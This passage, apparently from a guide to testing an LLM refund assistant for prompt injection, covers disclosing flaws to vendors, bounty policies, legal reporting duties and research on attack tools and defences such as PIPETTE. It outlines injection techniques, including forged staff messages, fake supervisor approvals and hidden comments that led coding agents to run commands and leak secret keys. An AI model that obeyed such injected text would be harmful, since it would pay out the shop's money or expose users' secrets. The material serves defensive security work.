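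5. Agree a date. The shop, the tester and the vendor decide when they will publish and what happens if the repair is late.
6. Verify the repair.
7. Publish, if anyone outside needs the information. The refund tool's missing check concerns only this shop, but the vendor's other customers may have to install an update or search their old tickets.

The fourth step has to come before the fifth because, if the shop announced its own repair first and mentioned forged staff messages, readers could try the same forgery on every other shop that uses the ticket system. CodeWall was able to publish nine days after it found the flaws in Lilli partly because McKinsey had already closed the open endpoints on its own servers. A vendor with many customers will probably need longer than that.

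If the vendor is slow, the evidence can also be deleted while the vendor still needs it. Under the rules of engagement, the tester deletes everything 30 days after the shop has retested its repair. The shop might finish in a week, while the vendor is still trying to reproduce the forged message. The shop and the tester should therefore agree in writing to keep the evidence of that message for longer.

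To verify the repair, the tester should call the refund tool directly, once for an order with no return, which must now fail, and once for a returned order, which must still work. Resending the original email is a poor test because it obtained a refund in only 9 of 50 attempts on the copy, so a single attempt would fail 82 per cent of the time even without a repair. After the direct calls, the attacking tool can try new emails on the copy to check for other ways to get a refund without a return.

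### What goes into each report

| | Private report | Public report |
|---|---|---|
| Effect | The refund, the order and the ledger entry | What an attacker could do, in plain words |
| Attack text | The exact email, with its headers and thread | The kind of deception, without reusable text |
| Conditions | Model version, settings, dates, and successes out of attempts | The affected versions or dates |
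| Data | Which records the tester saw, and where copies remain | Whether the test exposed anyone's data |
| Cause | The missing check, and the fault in the ticket system | The same, once the repairs are in place |
| Repair | A suggested fix and a way to test it | What customers should do, and what is still open |

The private report contains a working attack on any agent that reads it. If the tester sends it to the shop's support address, the ticket system will pass it to the refund assistant, which may act on the email quoted inside. The vendor may also use an agent to sort its incoming mail. The tester should therefore encrypt the report and send it to a named person.

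A person should also check the report if the attacking tool drafted it. Anthropic may close theoretical or false reports from scanners and language models, and requires a working proof with every submission.

Withholding the attack text from the public report makes the claims harder to check, which was one of Kiledjian's complaints about CodeWall. The tester can publish a hash of the withheld email and release the text later, so that readers can confirm it is the same email. If the repair is public, withholding the text may delay attackers only briefly. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* describes how the security analyst Himanshu Anand compared the old and new code of React, a popular web framework, and built a working exploit in half an hour with a language model's help. But outsiders can't see the shop's code, so they would have to rediscover the attack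 by sending emails.

### Which reports AI vendors accept

A tester who finds a flaw in someone else's product may have nobody to report it to. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, studied the disclosure policies of 264 companies whose products rely substantially on AI. In the January 2026 version, 36 per cent of them had no public channel for reporting a flaw, and only 18 per cent mentioned AI security in their policies. Among companies that provide models, only 8 per cent had no channel, and about half mentioned AI.

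Few vendors' policies mention prompt injection or jailbreaking, and reports of prompt injection are accepted much more often among those that do. Ten policies accept reports of prompt injection and four exclude them (71 per cent acceptance), whereas three accept reports of jailbreaks and eight exclude them (27 per cent).

Google gives two reasons for excluding jailbreaks: a jailbreak affects only the user's own session, and fully preventing them may be infeasible. The first reason doesn't apply to an indirect injection that reaches another person's data, or to the refund email, because the shop loses money if that attack succeeds.

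A report's wording may affect how the vendor receives it. Nine policies accept flaws described as unauthorised access to data, eight accept flaws in authorisation, and none exclude either. The tester should therefore say first that an outsider can post a message under a staff member's name, then explain that the message also fools a language model.

Among vendors that explain their exclusions, the most common reason, given by eight, is a lack of demonstrable impact. Testers can answer that objection better with a working exploit than with an argument. An exploit helps less with the seven vendors that exclude expected model behaviour, because they already accept that the model will sometimes behave that way.

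Piao and colleagues studied vendors' published policies, which can differ from what vendors do. Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, had fixed a prompt injection flaw although its policy doesn't mention AI. A tester should try reporting a flaw to such a vendor before assuming that it will refuse the report. The study also leaves out companies that only install a chatbot on their website. The researchers' preliminary look at smaller vendors that use ready-made AI suggests that their policies don't yet address AI flaws.

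### Where ordinary disclosure fits poorly

LLM applications cause trouble at each stage of reporting and fixing a fault. With conventional software, the reporter lists the steps, the vendor repeats them and sees the fault, and customers install a higher-numbered version.

The vendor may repeat the steps and see nothing, because the model's behaviour varies between runs. Five vendors in the study exclude flaws that they cannot reproduce. OpenAI's bounty for AI safety risks covers outside text that reliably hijacks a victim's agent. The behaviour must be reproducible at least 50 per cent of the time, according to ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse*. The refund email's 18 per cent success rate would be too low, even though an attacker could keep sending it. Reporters should therefore state both the success rate and the chance of success over several attempts, because a vendor that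 tries the email twice may otherwise close the report.

Hosted models can also change without notice. If the provider replaces the model, the attack may stop working, and the vendor may then record the fault as fixed when nobody has fixed it. A later model could make the attack work again. This is another reason to verify the repair by calling the refund tool directly, since the result doesn't depend on the model.

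A hosted service often has no version number for customers to check. Security teams usually track flaws by their CVE identifiers, which label entries in a public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. Scanning programs use the catalogue to warn a company that it is running an affected version. OpenAI generally assigns identifiers for software it distributes but not for faults on its own servers. This makes sense for updates, since customers have nothing to install, but a customer who wants to know whether their data was at risk last month has no catalogue entry to consult. Microsoft did get an identifier for EchoLeak, even though it repaired that flaw entirely on its own servers.

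Finally, one weakness can affect many products. Piao and colleagues point out that a fault in an application may come from a model its vendor doesn't control. They recommend that such vendors either forward reports to the model provider or name the AI services they use. But the provider may not regard the problem as its own. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* covers only systems that Anthropic owns, operates or controls, so it wouldn't cover a report about a shop's assistant, even one that ran on Claude.

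If the tester finds the same forgery in three ticket systems, each vendor needs its own report. Under Anthropic's bounty rules, reporters need the company's written permission before telling anyone else about a flaw in its systems, but they are free to report similar flaws to other organisations. The tester can likewise describe each vendor's fault to that vendor alone, and can propose the same publication date to all three, because otherwise the first vendor to publish will expose the customers of the other two.

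### Bargury's objection to private reporting

Vendors ask researchers to report successful prompt injections privately, which implies that publishing one would be irresponsible. In April 2025 the security researcher Michael Bargury argued against this practice in *There Is Nothing Responsible About Disclosure Of Every Successful Prompt Injection*, on the grounds that nobody can fix prompt injection. A vendor can block the reported text, but researchers will find another that works, often the same day. If the vendor then calls the problem fixed, its customers will think they are safe, even though an attacker who takes control of the agent can still do anything the agent can do.

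Bargury sees this exposure as a design choice in which vendors accept risk in return for a more powerful agent. Customers bear the consequences, and he thinks they can judge the choice only if they have seen vivid examples of what could go wrong. Private reporting keeps those examples from them.

He would treat injections like malware. Researchers who find a new virus share it publicly as soon as possible, "or rather its hash", instead of reporting it privately to Microsoft as a flaw in Windows. That qualification weakens the comparison. A hash lets defenders recognise a malicious file without letting anyone rebuild it, but it cannot do the same for an attack email, because changing a single word produces a different hash. Publishing the email itself would give it to attackers. The comparison therefore supports describing a new kind of attack quickly, but not releasing working attack text.

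Bargury makes an exception for flaws that a vendor can fix, and says that disclosure should be about the agent's architecture instead of a specific prompt. The refund attack falls under this exception, because a check for returns in the refund tool would stop it however the email was worded. Until the shop adds the check, publishing the attack would mainly help thieves. Secrecy does little harm in the meantime, because the shop already knows about the risk and no one else can act on it.

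Published fixes show that vendors can close such routes. GCVE's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, a page in a public vulnerability database, lists 19 flaws of this type. In a set of agent tools from Amazon, a crafted prompt could make the agent run code without a person's consent, because one tool passed on a setting that turned off the consent request. Amazon fixed this in August 2026. In October, GitLab fixed a flaw that let one user insert text into an agent's instructions and cause commands to run under other users' names.

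Secrecy about the ticket system is harder to defend, since other shops could protect themselves if they knew about the forged messages. Google's Project Zero, which looks for flaws in widely used software, has tried a compromise. Willis (2025) announced that, within about a week of reporting a flaw, the team would publish the vendor and product names, the date of the report and the deadline, but no technical details. Other shops would learn from such a notice that a problem exists, but not which feature to switch off, and attackers might start looking for the flaw.

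### Bounties without public identifiers

Some vendors pay for a report and then tell their customers very little. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* describes an attack that Aonan Guan developed with help from two Johns Hopkins University researchers. It worked on three agents that do programming work on GitHub. Guan hid instructions in titles and comments that the agents read during their tasks, and the agents ran commands and revealed secret keys. Two of the agents started automatically, while GitHub's Copilot acted only after a user assigned it the task.

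All three vendors confirmed the findings and paid. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet*, none of them assigned a CVE identifier or published an advisory. (Microsoft owns GitHub.)

| Vendor | Bounty | Reported change | Reported reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $100 | Blocked one command and revised its security documentation | None |
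| Google | $1,337 | Added protective instructions to the system prompt | None |
| GitHub | $500 | None | A known architectural limitation |

Only GitHub's explanation is on record, and it changed. GitHub first dismissed the report as a known issue that it could not reproduce.

Anthropic may have paid Guan so little because it treated the report as a matter for its documentation. Its bounty rules let it pay $100 for a report that leads it to describe a risk there. These rules date from May 2026, six months after the payment, so Anthropic may have applied different ones to Guan. Treating the report this way would also be hard to reconcile with Anthropic's own severity rating of 9.4 out of 10.

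The lack of an identifier matters most to customers who have pinned an older version of the tool. Their scanners won't flag the problem, and their security teams may never hear of it. Customers still need an advisory despite GitHub's explanation. If the vendor can't fix the architecture, they need to be told to protect themselves, for example by keeping secret keys away from any agent that reads strangers' comments.

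The reported changes also support Bargury's point about calling problems fixed. Guan told SecurityWeek that Google's agent still has the same tools under its new instructions, and that the attack on Anthropic's agent still works in principle with different text. He had not attempted a full bypass after Anthropic's change, so his claim about Anthropic's agent is a judgement about the design rather than a demonstrated exploit.

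Vendors have no settled practice for assigning identifiers to flaws. Willison's *The Summer of Johann* lists a 2025 CVE identifier for an earlier GitHub Copilot flaw, in which an injection switched on automatic approval for the agent's commands. In August 2026, researchers showed that a single malicious GitHub post could take over coding agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. This time Anthropic released several patches and assigned an identifier, according to eSecurity Planet's *Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents*. A tester who reports a flaw in a vendor's product should ask at the start whether the vendor will assign an identifier, and include the answer in the publication agreement.

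### How long to keep a machine-found flaw private

AI laboratories also use models to look for flaws in other organisations' software, so they have to set disclosure deadlines. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* currently gives maintainers 90 days before publication. For reports from 1 January 2027, Anthropic aims to publish serious flaws after 30 days and others after 45, or as soon as a patch is out. Maintainers who are making progress can ask for another 14 days. If attackers are already using the flaw, the deadline is seven days. Full technical details usually follow 30 days after the patch. A human researcher generally reviews each finding before Anthropic sends it.

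OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) likewise covers flaws that AI agents find in other companies' software. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs* reports that Google Project Zero now publishes details of a flaw 90 days after reporting it, whether or not a patch exists, and will cut this to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 in January 2028. Under Project Zero's previous *90+30 policy*, if a vendor released a patch on day 83, the details stayed secret until day 113. They would now be published on day 90, leaving the vendor's customers a week to install the patch.

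Both organisations' main reason is that if one model can find a flaw, another probably can too, so a long silence protects fewer people than it once did. Anand, for example, was the eleventh person in six weeks to report a flaw that let shoppers pay nothing at an online store. In another case that The Decoder describes, a researcher agreed five days of secrecy with Linux distributors, but within hours other people had independently found and published the same class of flaw.

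A shorter patch deadline doesn't make anyone repair software faster. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws in 680 open-source projects and knew of patches for 629, about 12 per cent. Some of those reports were probably recent, and maintainers may have patched other flaws without telling Anthropic, but the backlog is large. In ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*, the researcher Marcus Hutchins warns that maintainers will eventually burn out and give up.

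Dahlman (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, argued that how easily others can rediscover a flaw found with a language model depends on the effort the search took. Many people can repeat a search that ran on a small home computer, but far fewer can repeat one that cost tens of thousands of dollars. He was replying, in a discussion among open-source maintainers, to one who was tempted to assume that all such flaws are easy to rediscover and to stop keeping them secret. Dahlman also argued that abandoning secrecy would only interrupt maintainers more often without getting anything fixed.

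The refund test had a budget of $500 for the attacking tool's model, so a criminal could afford the same search. This is a reason to give the ticket vendor a short deadline. The shop and the tester could propose 45 days, with another 14 if the vendor is making progress, and should settle the deadline before they send the details. Without one, they could wait indefinitely. Anthropic's requirement of written confirmation, for example, has no time limit.

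### Legal duties to report

An agreed publication date doesn't postpone any notice the law requires. According to *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on disclosure policy, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to report actively exploited vulnerabilities within 24 hours through a single EU platform, starting on 11 September 2026. They also need a working policy for coordinated disclosure.

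The tester's $80 refund should not count as active exploitation, because the shop permitted it. The duty could arise if criminals were already forging staff messages, so the shop should search its old tickets for forged approvals and tell the vendor at once if it finds any. The vendor would then need legal advice on whether the act covers its product, particularly if it offers the ticket system only as a hosted service. The shop built the assistant for its own use and doesn't sell it, so it is probably not a manufacturer under the act.

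Personal data breaches have a separate deadline under the General Data Protection Regulation. An organisation generally has 72 hours after learning of a breach to notify its regulator, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the tester sees a real customer's file, the rules of engagement require the tester to call the shop within 30 minutes, which leaves the shop nearly three days to find out whose file it was and decide whether it has to notify anyone.

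## What the results support, and what they do not

One forbidden refund in the ledger proves that a stranger can get money from the shop by email, even if every later attempt fails. A campaign without a forbidden refund supports a much weaker claim, that the emails the tool sent, within a limit of 2,000, failed on this version of the assistant. It does not prove that no email would work, because the tester has tried very few of the emails someone could write.

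Those few are not a random sample either. *AutoPI* groups injections into classes by technique, meaning the way the attacker constructs the text, and expresses the problem as an inequality. Let $R_c$ be the share of scenarios in which the target survives a determined attacker who uses only class $c$. Attackers can choose the class where the target does worst, so its real robustness is the lowest $R_c$ in the set $C$ of all classes. A test that covers only a smaller set $S$ finds the lowest value within $S$:

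$$\min_{c \in S} R_c \;\ge\; \min_{c \in C} R_c$$

Leaving out a class of attack can therefore make the target look safer, but never less safe. Suppose the refund assistant resists claims of authority in 98 per cent of scenarios and fake system notices in 60 per cent. A tester who tries only claims of authority will report 98 per cent. An upper bound on the attack success rate, calculated from a run of failed attacks, has the same weakness because it covers only the classes tested.

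### Why a campaign may find nothing

A narrow attack library is the most obvious cause. Chang and colleagues describe injections by nine properties, such as whether the instruction takes effect immediately or waits for a condition, and whether it arrives in one message or several. Across nine public benchmarks combined, 13 per cent of the possible pairings of these properties had no test. When they generated variants of 40 office tasks from AgentDojo to fill such gaps, some succeeded in ways the original cases had not revealed.

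A weak attacking tool can be just as misleading. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) cites three success rates against GPT-5-nano on the same benchmark: 11 per cent for an attacker trained with plain reinforcement learning, 86 per cent for RL-Hammer and 95 per cent for PISmith. The figures come from PISmith's developers, who had an interest in the result, but that is unlikely to explain so large a gap. Similarly, AutoInject succeeded on about a fifth of the tasks against a model that had resisted nearly every template.

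Even a strong attack tool can overlook an effective technique when it chooses which ones to try. *AutoPI* cites Google's tests of Gemini 3.8 Flash, in which a general adaptive attacker failed in 60 per cent of scenarios at 150 attempts. An attacker restricted to one technique, faking a new turn in the conversation, failed in only 36 per cent. A tester with a fixed budget should use part of it for searches restricted to one technique each.

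Attacks can also fail because of the environment, for reasons unrelated to security. An agent that can't carry out the attacker's goal will look as if it had resisted. *AutoPI* controls for this by giving each attacker goal to the target directly, as if the user had asked for it, and counting the goals that the target completed at least once in 50 runs. On the copy of the refund assistant, the tester could put the order for the $80 refund in the shop's own instructions. If the assistant can't find the refund tool, the tester can't infer from 2,000 failed emails whether it would obey a stranger.

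Finally, a result can become outdated when the provider replaces the model, a developer edits the system prompt, or the shop adds a tool that no earlier attack tried to reach, such as one for changing delivery addresses. A newer model isn't necessarily safer in every respect. According to *AutoPI*, Anthropic found that training Claude to recognise injections in tool results made early versions more likely to follow instructions in text that a user had pasted. After any of these changes, the shop should rerun its saved attacks and pay for at least a short new search.

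### The PIPETTE study

Many successful attacks can also give false reassurance if the owner uses them to repair the model. Developers commonly collect these attacks and retrain the model to resist them, which seems to imply that a bigger collection makes a better defence. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested that assumption in November.

Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026) built PISmith to expose defences that look safe only because nobody has attacked them properly. Like RL-Hammer, it uses reinforcement learning to train a model that writes injections. In a comparison, each tool attacked Qwen3-4B, a small public model, on 560 practice tasks. PISmith succeeded on 68.75 per cent of the tasks and collected 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39 per cent and collected 4,282.

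The researchers then retrained one copy of the model on each collection and tested both copies against three attacks that neither had seen. One attack used a set of fixed texts imitating chat formatting, and the other two were adaptive searches with about 250 attempts per task. For each copy, the researchers reported the most successful of the three attacks. That attack succeeded in 19 of 40 tasks against the copy trained on PISmith's larger collection, and in 11 against the copy trained on RL-Hammer's.

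They repeated the comparison with a second model, Llama-3.1-8B, and a second retraining method, in which the model copies recorded examples of correct behaviour instead of learning from rewards. They also tried their own tool, PIPETTE-Red.

| Model and retraining method | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | PIPETTE-Red's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, rewards | 11 of 40 | 19 of 40 | 8 of 40 |
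| Qwen3-4B, examples | 6 of 40 | 5 of 40 | 1 of 40 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, rewards | 10 of 40 | 11 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, examples | 6 of 40 | 8 of 40 | 2 of 40 |

PISmith's collection produced the weaker defence in three of the four setups, but two of those differences amount to only one or two tasks. On Llama, the two collections were nearly the same size, at 1,783 and 1,671 attacks, so the Llama results provide little evidence about the effect of size.

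The main result is also uncertain. The 95 per cent Wilson interval is 33 to 63 per cent for 19 of 40 and 16 to 43 per cent for 11 of 40. The intervals overlap, so some or all of the gap could be due to chance. They also do not account for variation between repeated training runs. The copy trained on RL-Hammer's attacks completed only 53 of 97 normal tasks, compared with 59 for the other copy, so some of its apparent resistance may come from getting less done.

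The 40 tasks also don't represent ordinary use. He and colleagues chose tasks in which simple attacks had already hijacked the unprotected Qwen3-4B, because attacking all 420 available tasks with both searches would have taken up to 209,160 runs for each model tested. The chosen tasks are a stress test of known weak spots, so a rate of 47.5 per cent on them doesn't mean that nearly half of all attacks would work.

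The study does establish that a larger collection doesn't guarantee a stronger model. Zorz (2026) concludes in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that when a vendor says it tested its agent against thousands of successful attacks, buyers can fairly ask how many were really the same attack.

### One technique in many wordings

He and colleagues think that is what happened. Once a tool finds a trick that works, such as telling the agent that the user's task is already finished, it can earn reward by repeating the trick on task after task. RL-Hammer and PISmith both have features meant to encourage variety, but these respond to differences in wording. RL-Hammer's developers reported that their tool could satisfy such a measure by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. A model retrained on the resulting attacks may learn to resist thousands of versions of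 one trick but remain vulnerable to others.

To test this explanation, the researchers had a language model describe how each successful attack redirected the agent, leaving out details such as account numbers. They then used a statistical method called dictionary learning to reduce the descriptions to at most 32 recurring techniques. Another model graded, from 0 to 1, how completely those techniques explained attacks from outside the collection.

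This score should rise as a tool's collection grows if the tool keeps discovering techniques that outside attackers also use. On Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's score levelled off near 0.20, and PISmith's stopped improving or fell after the first two of nine stages. PIPETTE-Red's reached about 0.60. The grading model is a weak point because nobody has compared its grades with human judgements. The researchers also don't claim that low coverage is the only cause of the weaker defences.

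*AutoPI* cites a similar result from *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026). Adding machine-written attacks to the training data, where the added attacks clustered around two templates, raised the success rate of an unseen kind of attack from 25.7 to 30.7 per cent.

### How PIPETTE rewards new techniques

PIPETTE-Red gives the attacking model an extra reward for each attack:

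$$r_{\text{cov}} = \Phi \times (1 - ES)$$

Here $\Phi$ is 1 if the attack works and 0 if it fails, and $ES$ scores how fully known techniques explain it. A working attack with a score of 0.9 gets a reward of 0.1, while one with a score of 0.2 gets 0.8. A failed attack gets no reward, however strange its text. The researchers rebuild the list of techniques every 25 training steps, and a new technique soon stops earning the extra reward.

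PIPETTE-Red collected 8,299 working attacks on Qwen3-4B, more than PISmith did, and training on its attacks produced the strongest defence in every setup. The size of PISmith's attack set was therefore not what harmed the model trained on it. The variety of PIPETTE-Red's attacks plausibly explains the improvement, but the tool also worked on 12 tasks at a time, compared with four for the other tools, and that alone could have helped.

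The complete PIPETTE system also changes the retraining so that the model learns to check whether the data it has just read contains an instruction, and whether each planned tool call serves the user's request. He and colleagues ran both adaptive searches against three models trained this way, and the searches succeeded in 0 to 10 per cent of the 40 tasks. The largest change was on GPT-OSS-20B, where the stronger search broke 37 of 40 tasks before the retraining and 4 afterwards. Qwen3-4B also completed slightly more normal tasks than before, 63 of 97 instead of 60.

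These results are encouraging, but the attacks came from a small model with 4 billion parameters, and its instructions contained nothing specific to PIPETTE. An attacker with a better model, more attempts or knowledge of the two checks might do better.

### Counting techniques and permissions

A test report should give the number of techniques that worked as well as the number of successful attacks, because the two counts can rank tools in opposite orders. In *AutoPI*'s tests on AgentDojo, the tool from *Climbing the Hill* broke 84.1 per cent of scenarios using 21 of 34 known techniques, and over 99 per cent of its successes included a claim of authority. AutoPI's broadest search broke 42.9 per cent but used 31 techniques. The technique count favours AutoPI, which works through the same list that its developers use for scoring. On a measure of variety that ignores the list, another tool matched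 or beat it across all scenarios.

Suppose the ledger shows that the refund assistant issued a refund for each of the 31 emails the attacking tool listed as successful. A person reads the emails and finds that 26 claim a supervisor's approval in different words, four imitate a notice from the returns warehouse, and one says in French that staff have already checked the order. The tester has found three techniques, all of which use the assistant's permission to issue a refund without a recorded return.

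These counts help the shop choose a repair. A filter that recognised only claims of approval would block 26 of the 31 emails, or 84 per cent, and leave two techniques working. Changing the permission would stop all 31. *ASPIRE* (2026), which describes another automated tool, similarly counts unique combinations of consequence, method and environment. According to *AutoPI*, in ASPIRE's results for three defences, a filter called PIGuard lowered the success rate most but removed only 12.5 per cent of the unique vulnerabilities. None of the three reduced the number of methods that worked.

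Repairs that restrict the flow of data or the use of tools also have drawbacks. In CaMeL, for example, one model plans the tool calls from the user's request alone, while a second model, which has no tools, reads the untrusted text. He et al. compared CaMeL with two filters and with their own retraining on Qwen3-4B, averaging over five kinds of fixed attack.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | User's tasks completed under attack | User's tasks completed with no attack |
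|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 44% | 62% |
| PromptGuard (filter) | 10% | 26% | 64% |
| PIGuard (filter) | 3% | 34% | 64% |
| CaMeL (separation) | 2% | 37% | 58% |
| PIPETTE (retraining) | 0.5% | 58% | 65% |

PromptGuard's results varied by attack type, which its average doesn't show. It stopped every attack of two kinds but let through 31 per cent of another kind. Both filters also seem to have no downside until an attack arrives, when they discard the whole document or message, including the part the user needs. The refund shop can't use PIPETTE's retraining because it rents its model, but it can change what the refund tool accepts.

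### Two repairs of the refund assistant

Suppose the shop is considering two repairs. The first is a filter that holds back any incoming email that appears to contain instructions for the model. The second lets the assistant request a refund but not issue one, and the refund is paid after a member of staff approves it in a system the assistant cannot write to. Either way, the tester should retest with the original attack, variants of it and normal tasks.

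The original email will probably fail against the filter, which is weak evidence because the filter's developers may have used that very email. Variants are a harder test. *TRACER* (2026) reports how a model retrained to resist planted text in retrieved documents coped with attacks further and further from its training:

| Attack | Success before retraining | Success after retraining |
|---|---|---|
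| Original templates | 65.5% | 6.1% |
| New wordings | 62.7% | 10.0% |
| Attacks adapted to the channel | 68.8% | 18.1% |
| Attacks aimed at the defence itself | 70.0% | 23.8% |

The retraining still helped a great deal in the last row, but about four times as many attacks got through as a developer would have expected from testing only the original templates.

For the shop's filter, the variants should include the warehouse notice, the French email and an attack split between two emails that each look harmless. Testers should try the forged staff message separately, because the filter may skip messages that the ticket system attributes to staff. Chang and colleagues warn that attackers can evade restrictions on untrusted sources by getting their text into a trusted one. After these tests, the attacking tool should run a new search with access to the filter's verdicts.

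Normal tasks matter as much as attacks. An honest customer may write, "Your supervisor told me on the phone that my refund was approved." The filter has to let that through, even though the attack uses almost the same words. If the shop receives 1,000 honest emails a day and the filter wrongly holds back 1 per cent, ten customers a day wait for an answer. The tester should also send a genuine question in a thread that already contains an attack, to see whether the customer still gets a reply.

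Because refunds now need a separate approval, an attack succeeds only if money is paid. The original email may still fool the model into requesting $80, so the tester must check whether the ledger shows a payment or only a request. The tester should then call the refund tool directly with no approval, with an approval for a different order, with an approval for a smaller amount, and twice with the same valid approval, including two calls at the same moment. Only the first use of the valid approval may succeed. Because ordinary code decides whether to issue the refund, a few well-chosen calls give stronger evidence than thousands of emails.

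The remaining variants target the person who approves refunds. The approval screen should show that person the order and the returns record rather than the assistant's summary, which may repeat the attacker's claim that a supervisor has agreed. Testing whether staff can be fooled needs a new agreement, because the current rules stop the test as soon as a message reaches an employee. For the normal tasks, the tester requests refunds for orders that customers have returned and measures the wait. To keep the number of approval requests manageable, the shop could let code approve refunds that have a matching return and send only the exceptions to a person.

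With the approval in place and these tests passed, the shop can say that an email alone cannot make the assistant pay out, as long as the tool's code and permissions stay the same. The tests don't show that the assistant resists prompt injection, because the model may still generate false promises of refunds and the search tool can still open every customer's file. The filter might reduce false requests to staff, so it may be worth adding, but the shop should not rely on it to protect the money.
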